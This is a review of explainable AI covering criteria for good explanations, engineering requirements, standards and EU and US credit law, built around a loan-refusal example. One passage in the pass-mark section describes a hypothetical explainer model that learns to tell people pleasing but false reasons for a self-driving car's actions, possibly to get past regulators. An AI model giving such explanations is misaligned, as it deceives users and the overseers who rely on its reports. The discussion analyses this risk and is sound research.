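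These findings describe what people do, which doesn't establish what an explanation should do. If people select causes in a biased way, a system that copies them may give explanations that feel natural but mislead. Still, the findings concern the person receiving the explanation much more directly than most of the technical criteria do.

### What the lists share and what they leave out

The table below compares the lists with Besold and Uckelman's criteria. In the table, an explanation is accurate if it matches the model and true if it matches the world.

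| List | Communicative effectiveness | Sufficient accuracy | Sufficient truth | Epistemic satisfaction | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | Contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, context, controllability | Correctness, completeness | Coherence, in part | None | Consistency, continuity, confidence |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Parsimony | Fidelity | Plausibility, in part | None | Coverage, continuity, consistency, efficiency |
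| Phillips and colleagues | Meaningful | Explanation accuracy | None | None | Explanation, knowledge limits |
| Krutský and colleagues | Intuitiveness, actionability | Faithfulness | Verifiability | None | Robustness, scalability |
| Miller | Contrastive, selective, social | None | None | Causes over probabilities, in part | None |

Coherence and plausibility are only partial criteria for a good explanation, because an explanation can fit a person's beliefs even when those beliefs are false. For example, someone who believes in Zeus will find "Zeus causes thunder" a coherent explanation.

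All four technical lists include some form of faithfulness and a criterion meant to make explanations easier to understand, usually simplicity. But simplicity is a rough proxy for understanding, since a one-line formula doesn't help an applicant who can't read it.

Communicative effectiveness also requires that the recipient can act better afterwards. Only Krutský and colleagues make this a separate criterion. Dembinsky and colleagues group metrics from seven publications under actionability, but have no criterion of that name. None of the four technical lists includes the recipient's satisfaction, but this omission matters less because wrong explanations easily satisfy people.

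Earlier reviews show the same pattern. Of the 30 that Dembinsky and colleagues tabulate, 14 give no list of criteria. Among the other 16, only two pairs share a list. All but two of the 16 name faithfulness, fidelity or correctness. Ten include some kind of stability or consistency, and nine include simplicity or something close to it, but none names actionability or satisfaction.

Even where the lists agree on faithfulness, they define it somewhat differently. Suppose a lender refuses a loan for three reasons and truthfully names only one. Nauta and colleagues would call this explanation correct but incomplete, while Dembinsky and colleagues would count the omission against its fidelity. Krutský and colleagues also consider an explanation less faithful if it gives no information about confidence.

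### Criteria for different things

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up what the criteria apply to. The knowledge limits criterion applies to the AI system, and a bird program could meet it without explaining anything else. Efficiency applies to the explanation method, and compactness to the message. Coherence depends on the person, since the same letter may fit one applicant's beliefs and contradict another's.

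Some criteria concern the institution. The seventeen-item list included *counterability*, meaning that people have a way to object to a decision. Krutský and colleagues dropped it because it concerns the whole system, not the explanation method. That makes sense for choosing software, but their flowchart also assumes that the applicant wants to know how to get a different decision, and an applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake needs someone to complain to.

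Researchers' lists also depend on what they can measure. Dembinsky and colleagues left out context, which is how well an explanation suits a particular user's needs, largely because no automatic metric can capture it. They left out controllability partly because the only test they knew of required user interaction. They consider experiments with people the gold standard for whether explanations help, so these omissions reflect the scope of their review and don't show that the recipient matters less.

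Other lists cover what people hope to achieve with explanations. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) collects 29 such aims, including fairness, safety, trust and legal compliance, from more than 100 publications. It assigns them to five groups: users, developers, people affected by decisions, organisations that deploy systems, and regulators. Most of the publications asserted that explanations would help without testing this. For trust, more than sixty did so, while two found evidence of an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

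Langer and colleagues connect explanation methods to these aims in three steps. A method supplies information, the information helps someone understand the system, and that understanding affects whether she gets what she wanted. The context influences the last two steps. Separating the steps helps identify why an explanation failed. The lender may have sent the wrong information, or the applicant may have misunderstood it. She may also have understood that her debt was too high but lacked the money to reduce it.

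Langer and colleagues also use "epistemic" differently from Besold and Uckelman. For a regulator who wants a fair system, they distinguish between the system being fair (substantial satisfaction) and her being able to tell whether it is (epistemic satisfaction). Being able to tell takes more than a feeling that her search is over.

### When criteria conflict

Even people who agreed on a list of criteria would have to choose between them, because improving an explanation on one criterion can make it worse on another. For example, shortening an explanation can make it less complete. Phillips and colleagues describe a neuroscience professor who gives a colleague the full technical account of a finding, an undergraduate the main points, and her parents something simpler still. Each version may be right for its audience, but the shorter ones leave out details a specialist would need.

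Contrastive explanations reduce this conflict. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, point out that one can completely explain why two cases differ without knowing every cause of either. Suppose the refused applicant has a colleague who got a loan. They have the same income and one missed payment each, but the colleague's debt is 20. If the applicant asks why the lender treated them differently, "your debt was above 20" is a complete answer because nothing else differed, even though it leaves out most of the formula. If she compares herself with the average applicant, all three inputs differ and she needs a longer answer. The person who picks the comparison therefore has a lot of control over the explanation, and a lender could pick a convenient one.

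Stability can conflict with faithfulness when a small change in the input makes the model's score jump. Suppose two applicants each have an income of 25 and one missed payment, but one owes 20 and the other 21. Their scores are 5 and −6, so the lender refuses both. The missed payment took nothing off the first score and 10 off the second, and a faithful explanation has to show this difference even though the applicants are almost identical. Nauta and colleagues require similar explanations only where the model's response is nearly the same. That removes the conflict if "response" means the score, but not if it means the decision.

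Coherence conflicts with faithfulness whenever a model has learned to rely on something irrelevant. For the cancer model that relied on the hospital's name, a heat map has to look absurd to be faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about metrics that compare explanations with what human experts marked as important, since these metrics give a low score to a truthful explanation of a bad model.

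Optimising for only one criterion can produce useless explanations. A heat map that highlights an entire image leaves out nothing relevant, and a method that gives the same reason for every decision is brief and perfectly stable.

### Importance changes with the use

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's priorities depend on what they need an explanation for. They asked 35 experts in explainable AI to rate twelve criteria from 1 to 5 for up to six uses. Each expert imagined one of five settings, such as lending, hiring or medical diagnosis. Another 32 people, recruited online because they owned financial assets, rated the criteria for five uses of an AI investment tool. The criteria included *translucence*, meaning that an explanation makes its own limits clear.

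These are the combined average ratings for three of the uses:

| Criterion | Auditing a model | Supporting a decision | Judging what a system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.66 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Translucence | 4.36 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Completeness | 4.28 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.60 | 4.07 | 4.24 |
| Actionability | 3.34 | 3.97 | 3.78 |
| Compactness | 2.84 | 3.09 | 3.58 |

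Faithfulness scored well throughout. Completeness scored almost a point higher for an audit than for supporting a decision, while comprehensibility scored higher for supporting a decision. The high ratings for translucence are striking because none of the four technical lists makes it a separate criterion. The investors cared more than the experts about explanations tailored to their needs, with an average rating of 3.88 against 3.14.

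The experts' ratings varied significantly with the use but not with the setting, which might suggest that auditors of loans and auditors of diagnoses want much the same thing. But with about seven experts per setting, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The participants also only imagined doing the tasks, and people who say they don't care much about brevity may still fail to finish a long explanation.

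### One list or many

A common list would let researchers compare methods and make it harder to report only the criteria on which their own method does well. Many papers have measured only coherence, which suggests that selective reporting is a real problem. Dembinsky and colleagues roughly rank the criteria, with fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, and coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They accept that the order may change with the use.

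However, researchers can game a fixed list. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that some methods already optimise for the metrics that people later use to judge them, so a good score may not mean much. Liao's ratings, though limited, also suggest that a single set of priorities is unlikely to suit both an auditor and a loan applicant.

Liao and colleagues suggest multiplying a method's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance for the intended use, then adding up the results. This accounts for differences between uses, but it lets strengths offset weaknesses that they shouldn't. With the importance ratings for supporting a decision, a method could make up for losing one point of faithfulness by gaining about 1.4 points of compactness, even though being short doesn't make a false explanation acceptable.

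It seems better to share definitions across uses but set priorities for each one, with minimum standards that no other strength can offset. Faithfulness clearly needs a minimum, and understanding probably does too, although Phillips and colleagues report that writers disagree about which matters more. A faithful explanation is no use to an applicant who can't follow it. Above those minimums, the lender could give an auditor a long, complete account and the applicant a short one that she can act on. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a clear threshold for what counts as good, so choosing the minimums would still take work.

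## Turning criteria into engineering requirements

A criterion can guide a system's design only if someone can check whether the system meets it. Engineers make this possible by writing requirements. A functional requirement states what a system must do, such as calculate a credit score. A non-functional requirement states a quality it must have, such as security. "The system shall be secure" is vague, so engineers break it down into statements they can test, such as "The system shall lock an account after five wrong passwords."

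In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed treating explainability this way. They examined how engineers could find out which explanations people need, specify them and verify the result, using a hypothetical hiring system as an example. Their long-term aim was a standard process for certifying software as explainable.

### Explainable to whom, and about what

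*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares the definition by Köhl and colleagues with several later ones. According to Köhl and colleagues, information explains an aspect of something if processing it in a given context makes any representative member of a target group understand that aspect. A system is explainable for that aspect, group and context if the system itself, another program, a person or some other means can produce such an explanation.

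Under this definition, whether the lender's system is explainable depends on who needs the explanation, what they need to understand and how much time they have. It may be explainable to an auditor who has a week to study how the formula treats debt, but not to an applicant reading about her refusal at home.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), which gives an earlier version of the definition, uses the example of a navigation system that directs a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The message log would explain the detour to an engineer, but the average driver needs something like a symbol on the map. A spoken explanation would not help a deaf driver, but this counts against the system only if the target group includes deaf people. It therefore matters who defines the target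 group, because designers can make a system "explainable" by leaving out people who can't use its explanations.

Bohlender and Köhl require real understanding but, unlike Besold and Uckelman, do not require the feeling of it. Leue and colleagues prefer a weaker definition, on which an explanation only has to contribute to understanding, because people often need several exchanges before they understand something. This definition is more realistic, but almost any true sentence about the loan formula contributes a little, so an engineer who adopts it still has to decide how much an explanation must contribute.

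### Ordinary methods at a truck maker

In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to apply nine established requirements techniques to explanations while thinking aloud. They worked on a real product, a driver-assistance feature called Active Side Guard Assist.

The participants first tried to find out which explanations people need, using interviews, brainstorming and task analysis (breaking a job into steps). They didn't agree on what an explanation was. The brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety, which are more concrete and easier to measure, and those doing task analysis couldn't tell where in the workflow an explanation belonged.

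Participants also struggled to write the requirements down. In structured sentences, explainability overlapped with fairness, transparency and accountability, and participants were unsure how to make any of these qualities measurable. Use case diagrams, which show who uses a system for what, had no good place for a quality that affects many uses. Softgoal graphs, which show how qualities help or hinder each other, revealed the trade-offs, but participants found them complex and hard to manage.

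When validating the requirements, the participants often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anyone. Those who checked legal compliance struggled with abstract terms, and no legal expert took part.

Habiba and colleagues conclude that the problems accumulate, because vagueness at the start leaves nothing definite to check at the end. Their results are preliminary and come from one company. They didn't repeat the exercise for another quality, such as usability, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble is specific to explanations. Still, agreeing on an aspect, an audience and a context at the start would have addressed the first problem.

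### A guideline for writing requirements

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) covers a later step, when a team already knows what needs explaining and has to write the requirement. Its guideline concerns the quality of the requirement's text, which is separate from the quality of the explanation because a team can write a clear requirement for a useless explanation.

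The researchers screened 70 papers, took eight as core sources and interviewed three developers, which gave them 24 candidate properties. They removed three that overlapped with others or had little to do with wording. Twenty practitioners then rated the remaining 21 for usefulness from 1 to 7. Most properties scored well, so the ranking relied mainly on a second task, in which each practitioner picked the five most and five least important.

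The final guideline lists ten properties that a requirement should have: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Singularity means that a requirement covers only one thing. Each property comes with a writing instruction. To make a requirement complete, for example, the writer must state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

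The guideline omits correctness, although it was one of the practitioners' most frequent choices. Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement captures what people need. They left out suitability for the audience for the same reason. That makes sense for a writing aid, but a requirement can follow the whole guideline and still not capture what people need.

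They built the guideline into a web tool that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The user enters a need for explanation, such as a complaint from an app review. The user or the tool decides whether to meet it with a direct reply, an explanation inside the app or a change to the system. Sometimes the best response to a confusing feature is to fix it. The tool drafts a requirement and scores it from 1 to 4 on each property, and the user revises it.

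In the evaluation, six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Everyone wrote by hand first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Eighteen developers then compared the results and rated neither set significantly better. They judged the tool's version easier to implement 124 times and the handwritten one 107 times, with 93 ties.

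The practitioners also used the guideline when they wrote requirements by hand, so the study measures what the tool adds to the guideline. It doesn't show whether the guideline itself improves anything.

One of the tool's worst-rated requirements called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but didn't specify which parts were confusing or how to check for success. A stronger language model would probably write better sentences, but it couldn't identify which parts had confused the reviewer either. Another of the worst-rated requirements was for error-free quantities of juice in a shopping list, which is a request to fix a bug.

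### Choosing a method that can meet the requirement

Once a requirement exists, the team needs a method that can supply the right information. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations on three dimensions so that teams can match needs to methods:

- **Source:** whether the explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from a separate system that observed it.
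- **Depth:** whether it covers only how the model used its inputs, or also how training produced the model.
- **Scope:** whether it justifies particular decisions or teaches people about the model more generally.

If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, for example, investigators will want to know how training led to the mistake, because this may show where else the system will go wrong. Sheh and Monteath are less demanding about a service robot that surprises its user. They think a plausible explanation may be better than the true one, provided it fits the robot's behavior in situations people are likely to see. This conflicts with the criterion of sufficient truth, and the explanation may badly mislead the user once the robot works somewhere new.

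In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a discipline of "explanation engineering". In this discipline, a team settles conflicts between its goals for different audiences, extracts information from the AI system, turns that information into explanations, designs the interface and evaluates the result. They observe that machine learning engineers often stop after extracting the information, so users may have to interpret a heat map themselves.

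Their discussion of self-driving cars shows how much the design can depend on when an explanation is required. An explanation before a turn gives the driver a chance to take over if the car has missed a pedestrian. It has to be almost instant, which may rule out a slow post-hoc method. However, an explanation before every turn would be tiresome. After an accident, the authorities need a log of what the car did and why.

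### Which criteria are ready to use

Sometimes no method can meet a requirement because researchers haven't worked out what the criterion means. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, offer a way to find such gaps and turn them into research tasks. They begin by classifying each criterion on three axes:

| Axis | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What the criterion constrains | The AI system, the explanation method, the explanation, the people involved or an institution |
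| Why it matters | It provides knowledge, guides action, prevents harm, shapes people's understanding and experience, or supports moral and legal justification |
| How one justifies it | By measurement or proof, as a means to an end, by ethical values, or by higher-order norms that regulate other requirements |

Fairness, for instance, constrains the AI system and matters because it prevents discriminatory harm. Its justification involves higher-order norms, because some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible and somebody has to decide which takes precedence. Classifying fairness as a constraint on the system helps to prevent the common mistake of trying to achieve it through better explanations. A better explanation may reveal that a loan model discriminates, but the lender has to change the model to stop the discrimination.

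In this method, experts first choose the goals they care about and map which other criteria those goals depend on. They then judge how feasible each criterion is by checking whether it has a clear definition, a formal expression, an algorithm that achieves it and a way to evaluate it. Finally, they turn whatever is missing into research tasks.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to human oversight, where a person must be able to reject malicious inputs and correct an AI system's errors. They choose responsibility and performance as the goals. To be responsible, the overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, the power to change the outcome and intentions that fit her role. Explanations can help mainly by improving her knowledge, so they must be understandable, suited to the context and quick enough to act on.

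Some of the dependencies on their map are debatable. For example, they hold that an AI system's robustness ultimately depends on the robustness of its explanations, but a system can be robust without explaining anything. The claim is more plausible if it means that an overseer can't judge the system's robustness from unstable explanations.

They reach these verdicts on feasibility:

| Verdict | Criteria | Reason |
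|---|---|---|
| Ready to implement | Faithfulness, robustness (of the system and of its explanations), low complexity, monitoring, actionability | Researchers have methods or tests, such as altering inputs to check faithfulness |
| Lacking mechanisms | Distinction (separating relevant from irrelevant factors), chronology (preferring recent causes) | Formulas exist, but explanation methods rarely implement them |
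| Lacking precise definitions | Effectiveness, suitability for the context, understandability | Researchers discuss them widely without agreeing on what to measure |
| Unexplored as a criterion for explanations | Resilience (security and safety) | Engineers know how to achieve it without explanations, but not how explanations could help |

Some of these criteria are only loosely "ready", since a test for faithfulness can exist but may not be reliable. Most of the ready criteria concern the model or the method, while those that lack definitions concern the person who receives the explanation. In Besold and Uckelman's terms, engineers have many more definitions and tests to work with for accuracy than for communicative effectiveness.

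Criteria that are each ready to become engineering requirements may still be hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues note that most of these criteria rely on feature attribution, but actionability fits better with models that reason through concepts people recognise.

Zhang and colleagues derive six tasks from these gaps, such as building explanation methods that respect causal order and running psychological studies to define effectiveness. The tasks usefully direct different disciplines to different problems. But they are broad for a method meant to produce problems researchers can benchmark, and "define effectiveness" mostly restates the gap. They acknowledge that the procedure depends on expert judgement, that other experts might draw a different map, and that nobody has yet validated it on a large scale.

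### Technical standards

Standards could save each team from starting from scratch. The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published jointly by two international standards bodies, defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It also lists the objectives of different groups, from developers to people affected by decisions, and gives guidance on choosing methods throughout a system's life. A team can use it to find suitable methods, but such guidance doesn't specify when an explanation is good enough.

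IEEE, an engineering association that also publishes standards, has tried to set testable levels. IEEE (2021) published IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which has levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. These are the levels for users of a robot:

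| Level | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

An assessor only has to check whether the required feature is present. This makes the test practical, but a robot with a "why" function could reach level 3 even if most users misunderstood its answers. Under the draft, a system also complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that calling a system "compliant" without stating its level for each group is misleading.

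They also describe an imaginary company that makes cleaning robots for hospitals. It chooses level 2 for users and records that levels 3 and 4 are unnecessary because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. Recording such reasons is a good habit for any team, because others can then challenge them.

A working group may produce a stricter standard. According to IEEE's *P2976 XAI*, the group plans to define mandatory and optional requirements that a system must satisfy to be recognised as explainable. AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI* still listed the project as a pre-draft in July 2024.

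### A requirement for the refused loan

The lender could write the following requirement for its refused applicants, with one pass mark for each of Besold and Uckelman's criteria. The numbers are illustrative, and the law may require additional content.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Recipient | An applicant whom the lender has refused, with no training in finance or computing |
| Content | The income, debt and missed payments that the system used; the applicant's score and the score she needed; the highest debt at which she would have got the loan if nothing else had changed, or a statement that no debt would have been low enough |
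| Timing | With the refusal, within one working day of the decision |
| Form | A letter of at most 120 words, without formulas or technical terms |
| Communicative effectiveness | Of 200 test readers, half get the letter and half get a bare refusal. At least 90% of those with the letter can pick, from four possible changes, the one that would have led to approval. They beat the other group by at least 30 percentage points |
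| Sufficient accuracy | For every letter, the formula approves the application at the stated debt and refuses it at one euro more. If the letter states that no debt would do, the formula refuses even at zero |
| Sufficient truth | In a monthly check of 300 letters against payslips and bank records, at least 99% have all three inputs right. The lender reconsiders any application where it finds an error |
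| Epistemic satisfaction | Of the readers who pick the right change, at least 80% report that they know why the lender refused |

The applicant with an income of 30 might then read: "We used an income of €30,000, a debt of €25,000 and one missed payment. Your score was −5, and you needed 10. With a debt of €20,000, you would have got the loan."

If the requirement were only "the system shall be explainable", the lender could claim to meet it by publishing its code, sending a chart of how much each input mattered, or writing "your application did not meet our criteria". A tester would have no grounds for rejecting any of these, but all three fail the longer requirement.

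To meet the longer requirement, the lender also has to store the inputs behind each decision and build a component that finds the highest acceptable debt. Finding that figure is easy with the loan formula, because more debt always lowers the score. In a black box, more debt might occasionally raise the score, and then the highest acceptable debt could make no sense as advice. The lender would have to choose a model in which more debt never raises the score, or rewrite the requirement.

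The accuracy threshold is 100% because the lender can check every letter automatically with little effort. Testing communicative effectiveness requires human readers, so its threshold has to allow for some failures and for chance variation in the sample. If 90 of 100 readers pick correctly, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. Satisfaction counts only among readers who picked correctly, so soothing readers who misunderstood the letter doesn't raise its score.

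The lender would probably split this into several smaller requirements to satisfy Obaidi and colleagues' property of singularity. That would make the work easier to track, but a letter should still have to pass all of them. The lender would also need separate requirements for other recipients, such as auditors.

### The risk of optimising for the pass mark

A fixed pass mark gives a team a reason to raise the score without improving the explanation. Gomes and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a second model that explains its actions. If the second model learns which explanations people like, it may report that the car stopped for a red light when the car actually stops whenever it rains. They add that a company could build such an explainer on purpose to get past regulators.

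Even a fair test of an explanation can measure whether people choose the right action rather than whether they understand the reason for it. Bohlender and Köhl point out that an engineer who receives a ready-made fix can repair a bug without understanding it. Similarly, a letter that read only "pay off €5,000 of your debt" would help most readers pick the right change, but they wouldn't know why it was right.

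One reply is that several criteria are harder to game than one. The story about the red light might please everyone, but it would fail a test that compared it with how the car behaves in the rain. The bare instruction to pay off €5,000 would fail on content and probably on satisfaction.

The lender can also change the questions from one test to the next and keep them from the people who write the letters. For instance, many readers of the sample letter would answer a new question about the missed payment wrongly, which would show the lender that the letter needs to explain how missed payments count.

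Doing without pass marks is also risky. The Daimler Truck participants had no clear criteria for success, and their discussions drifted towards wording and towards qualities that were easier to measure. Teams will optimise for something even without an agreed mark, and a written one is better because others can inspect and criticise it.

These replies don't fully answer the objection, because a team may stop working once it reaches 90%. The remaining tenth could be mostly people who read the language poorly, and an average would hide this. The lender should report results for such groups separately and set a minimum for each.

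## What law and financial supervisors demand

The lender's requirement for explanations to refused applicants must also satisfy the law. Several laws in Europe and the United States give applicants a right to reasons, but none specifies an explanation method or sets a pass mark. Bank supervisors have further requirements, mainly to ensure that banks understand the models they depend on.

### Europe's right to an explanation

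Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the regulation's only mention of an explanation of the decision is in a recital, a passage that helps interpret the law but isn't binding.

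The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the argument in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her, and the agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. The agency had sent her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting".

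An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency provided nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received what she was entitled to. She sued again. By then there were clear signs that the agency's account was wrong, because the score it had sent her indicated very good credit.

The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

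The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. The agency must do this even if its model is complicated. The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people can't use either for that purpose.

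The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. The sentence "With a debt of €20,000, you would have got the loan" fits this suggestion well. However, one such sentence may not always cover the "procedure and principles", since this one leaves out how the lender treats missed payments.

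The ruling includes versions of two of Besold and Uckelman's criteria. The phrase "actually applied" requires accuracy, and the requirement that people understand the reasons well enough to contest a decision is close to communicative effectiveness. The GDPR covers truth separately, by letting people see their data and have errors corrected. The ruling does not depend on whether CK feels satisfied.

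The ruling's weak point is that it doesn't oblige the agency to give CK the means of verification that the expert proposed, so she could receive a clear, concise and false explanation without being able to tell. The rules on trade secrets help a little. An organisation that considers some of the information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An official who sees the formula can compare it with the explanation, although CK cannot. The Court also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access where trade secrets were at stake.

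### Credit laws on both sides of the Atlantic

A lender can't necessarily avoid these duties by buying scores from someone else. In a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer really weighs the application herself, Article 15(1)(h) may not cover the applicant.

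The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, narrows this gap. Article 18(8) applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and request a review. Under the directive, national laws based on it apply from 20 November 2026.

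American law is older and more specific about what a refusal of credit must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the statute makes no exception for complicated models.

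However, an American notice can be accurate and still not very useful. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can just say "length of residence". It also allows a lender with a scoring system to pick the factors on which she fell furthest below the average applicant. Under the loan formula, the refused applicant scores exactly 10 points below the average applicant on each of income, debt and missed payments. A notice could therefore list all three without telling her that lower debt alone would have got her the loan.

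### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sorts the Act's duties to explain into three layers: documentation, instructions for deployers, and explanations for the people affected.

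| Provision | Main recipient | What the recipient must get | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | Technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters and performance | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret and use properly, with instructions covering its abilities and limits | 2 December 2027 |
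| Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | A system she can oversee effectively, which includes interpreting its output correctly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Person affected by a decision | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The first three dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. It moved the start date for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. It did so mainly because technical standards were late and countries had not set up their authorities in time.

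Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover it, but a refused applicant may not be able to rely on it yet because the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are postponed. The same amendment changed Article 111(2), under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, December 2027, only if their design changes significantly after it. Every credit-scoring system in use in late 2026 falls into this group. Read literally, these provisions mean that a lender doesn't have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 today, and may not have to for years if it doesn't significantly change its system's design. A court might read them differently.

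Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will probably matter more for loans.

### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

A lender that accepts these duties still has to choose an explanation method. Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank ten methods by how well they might support compliance. Each works on any type of model and appears in at least ten of the 30 surveys they consulted. SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, while DiCE and CEM give counterfactual explanations. Anchors finds a short rule for a single decision, while RuleFit, RuleSHAP and surrogate decision trees approximate the whole model with rules. PDP and ICE plot how the output changes with one input, PDP on average and ICE for each case.

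The researchers scored each method from 1 (not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited) on seven properties:

- **Faithfulness:** naming only inputs that matter, omitting none that matter, and covering the model's full rationale.
- **Robustness:** stability, and resistance to deliberate manipulation.
- **Complexity:** brevity, and level of detail.

ChatGPT drafted the scores from the researchers' guidelines. The three authors then reviewed the literature and ended up changing every one of them. A legal expert among the authors also worked out which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight (λ) of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The compliance score *S* of method *a* under article *r* is:

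$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s x_{a,s}}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

The formula takes a weighted average within each group of properties (faithfulness, robustness, complexity) and then a plain average across groups. Here *n* is the number of groups that the article requires, *p* runs over those groups, *s* runs over the required properties in a group, and *x* is the method's score divided by 5. A method gets no score if it is the wrong kind for the article. PDP, for instance, gets none under Article 86 because it can't justify a single decision.

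For example, Anchors scores 0.68 for Article 86, the average of its scores on three groups of properties. Its two required faithfulness scores are 4 and 3, which average 0.7 after division by 5. In the second group, Anchors scores 1 on stability, which is mandatory, and 3 on resistance to manipulation, which counts half. Their weighted average is 0.33 after the same division. Brevity is the only complexity property required, and Anchors gets the full 1.0.

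Sovrano and colleagues list only the top three methods for each article. The table below shows the results of applying their formula to all ten, along with the original scores in the order of the properties above.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5, 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RuleSHAP | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
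| Anchors | 4, 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 5, 3 | 0.68 | 0.53 | – |
| CEM | 5, 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| DiCE | 5, 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 0.67 | 0.61 | – |
| PDP | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | – | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| RuleFit | 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| ICE | 3, 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Decision trees | 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |

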